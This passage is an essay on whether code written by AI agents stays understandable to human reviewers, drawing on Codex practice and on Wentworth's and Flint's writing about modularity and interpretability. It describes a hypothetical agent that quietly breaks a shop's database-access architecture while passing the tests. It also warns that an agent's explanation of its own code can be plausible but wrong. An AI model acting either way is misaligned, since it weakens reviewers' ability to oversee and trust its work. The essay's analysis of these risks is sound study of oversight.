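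Readers also need to know why code was written the way it was. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives the example of an online shop whose architecture requires all database access to go through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue. The agent stores recent results in memory, and queries the database directly from another module to fill that store quickly. The change passes the tests and the shop gets faster. A reviewer who looks at the changed lines sees only a new import and a query. The agent's plan explains that the direct query is there to reduce delay, but the code doesn't.

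The example is invented, and the paper has no measurements of how often this happens, but it is plausible because it resembles the broken layers that Meng and Jackson found in human-written versions of RealWorld. The paper also describes old code that looks clumsy but handles a rare, undocumented fault. An agent that tidies such code may remove the protection and still pass every test. The paper proposes recording agents' plans and reasoning and showing them to reviewers as a graph. This helps only if the recorded reasons are the real ones, and a model's explanation of its own work can sound right and still be wrong.

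### Code meant for agents first

Lopopolo writes that the OpenAI team's repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility" and that its code doesn't always match human preferences in style. The team accepts this as long as the code is correct, maintainable and legible to later runs of Codex.

Much of what helped the agent would also help a new team member. Codex starts from a file of about 100 lines that lists where to find everything else. The agent can't see decisions engineers make in chat threads, so the team writes them into the repository, along with plans and a log of the reasons behind them, which many human teams never do. The team also prefers well-established tools, which are easier for a model because its training data included a lot about them, and which an experienced programmer is likely to know too.

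In other ways, human and AI readers have different interests. The team sometimes had Codex write its own version of part of a public library so that the agent could inspect and test all of it, but a programmer who already knew the library would have to learn the replacement. The team also doesn't require human review before it adopts changes, and people can approve most of the routine clean-up work in under a minute.

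Even perfectly clear code would have been hard for this team to keep up with. The three engineers who started the project would each have had to read about 3,000 lines every working day to keep pace as Codex wrote its million lines. At 500 lines an hour, that takes six hours a day. The seven engineers now on the team would each need more than two and a half hours a day. Lopopolo reports no test of how well an outsider could follow the program, so its legibility to people is unknown.

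Code that is legible to people is often legible to AI agents too, partly because models learned to program from human code. A name that is informative to a person, for example, is usually informative to a model. This overlap could shrink if further training wore away human habits, as Shavit predicts, especially if it also penalised long outputs, since comments and descriptive names take up tokens. Records of the reasons behind a design may last longer, because an agent starting a new session needs them as much as a new employee does.

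### Whether an AI's modules would match human categories

Even with good records, people could struggle to follow an AI's work if it divided a problem in ways that meant nothing to them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have a similar worry about the inner workings of neural networks. One of them, John Wentworth, gives a reason for optimism about the divisions in *Evolution of Modularity* (2019). He argues that modular structure in an evolved system matches modular structure in its environment. He draws on Kashtan and Alon's simulations, in which circuits formed modules around the subgoals that their changing goals shared.

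Animals, for example, may face new food while the air they breathe stays the same, and they have evolved a digestive tract separate from their lungs. Wentworth's counterexample is the ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins in every cell. The cell's needs from it hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious job of their own. The contrast isn't complete, because the smaller of the ribosome's two main parts reads the genetic message and the larger one links the amino acids. Wentworth also says he hasn't seen quantitative evidence on how often one part of an environment changes while others stay the same.

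If he is right, people who know an environment should recognise many of the modules that a designer builds for it. The environment of an invoicing program is largely the requests its owners make, and they already treat prices, taxes and deliveries as separate things, so an accountant might understand the modules an AI designs for it. The argument gives less reason to expect this where people don't know the environment well, as with radio waves among hundreds of tiny metal squares. It also doesn't apply to modules that arise for other reasons, such as those that a penalty on connections produced in networks whose task had no natural parts.

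People could recognise a module and still not know whether it does what its name suggests. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), Wentworth doubts that hand-built models are inherently easier to understand than neural networks. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, rain or the sprinkler makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret, but its calculations don't use the labels. If someone replaced the labels with random strings, the calculations would stay the same, but readers could no longer learn anything about the weather from the diagram.

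Wentworth takes interpreting a system to mean finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. He thinks it is no easier for a person to check that a variable labelled "tree" reliably stands for trees than to check the same of a neuron in a network. The label may even do harm by making people think they know what the variable stands for. Labels also mislead people in ordinary programs, for instance when a careless change leaves a variable called "price in cents" holding an amount in euros.

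A commenter on Wentworth's post agreed with the point but thought the title too strong, because size also matters. A hand-built model that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000. But if the hand-built model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, people can't understand either. The commenter expected hand-built methods to need billions of unlabelled parts to match human abilities, and suggested saying that such systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". The same reasoning suggests that people would find 200 lines of code with poor names easier to follow than 50,000 lines with good ones.

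Structure can also help a reader who has no labels. A programmer who opens a file with scrambled names may still recognise a sorting routine, or work out which inputs can affect which outputs. A person can also test whether a function's name is accurate by running the function on chosen inputs and checking the results. This is harder with a variable inside a large model, because it has no separate inputs for a person to set. That is one reason to expect modules in programs to stay easier to check than parts of neural networks.

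Checking each module isn't enough to know what the whole system does. Someone can understand transistors, processors, a programming language and the code that trains a neural network, and still not know what the trained network has learned. Engineers do build very large systems that people can understand, but they have to design the connections between modules to make that possible.

In *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint argues that a designer aims to produce both an object and a simple, accurate story about it, whereas a search only looks for an object that scores well. Some objects have no simple and accurate story, so asking an AI to explain a tangled 50,000-line module after writing it may produce a story that is simple but wrong.

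A coding agent can work either way. Meng and Jackson had the model write a short specification for each concept before any code, so people could correct each specification while it was still a page long. For a program that already exists, a person could ask the agent to predict what a particular change will do, then make the change and compare the result with the prediction. Enough correct predictions would be good evidence that the agent's account of the module is accurate, at least for the kinds of change that people tried.
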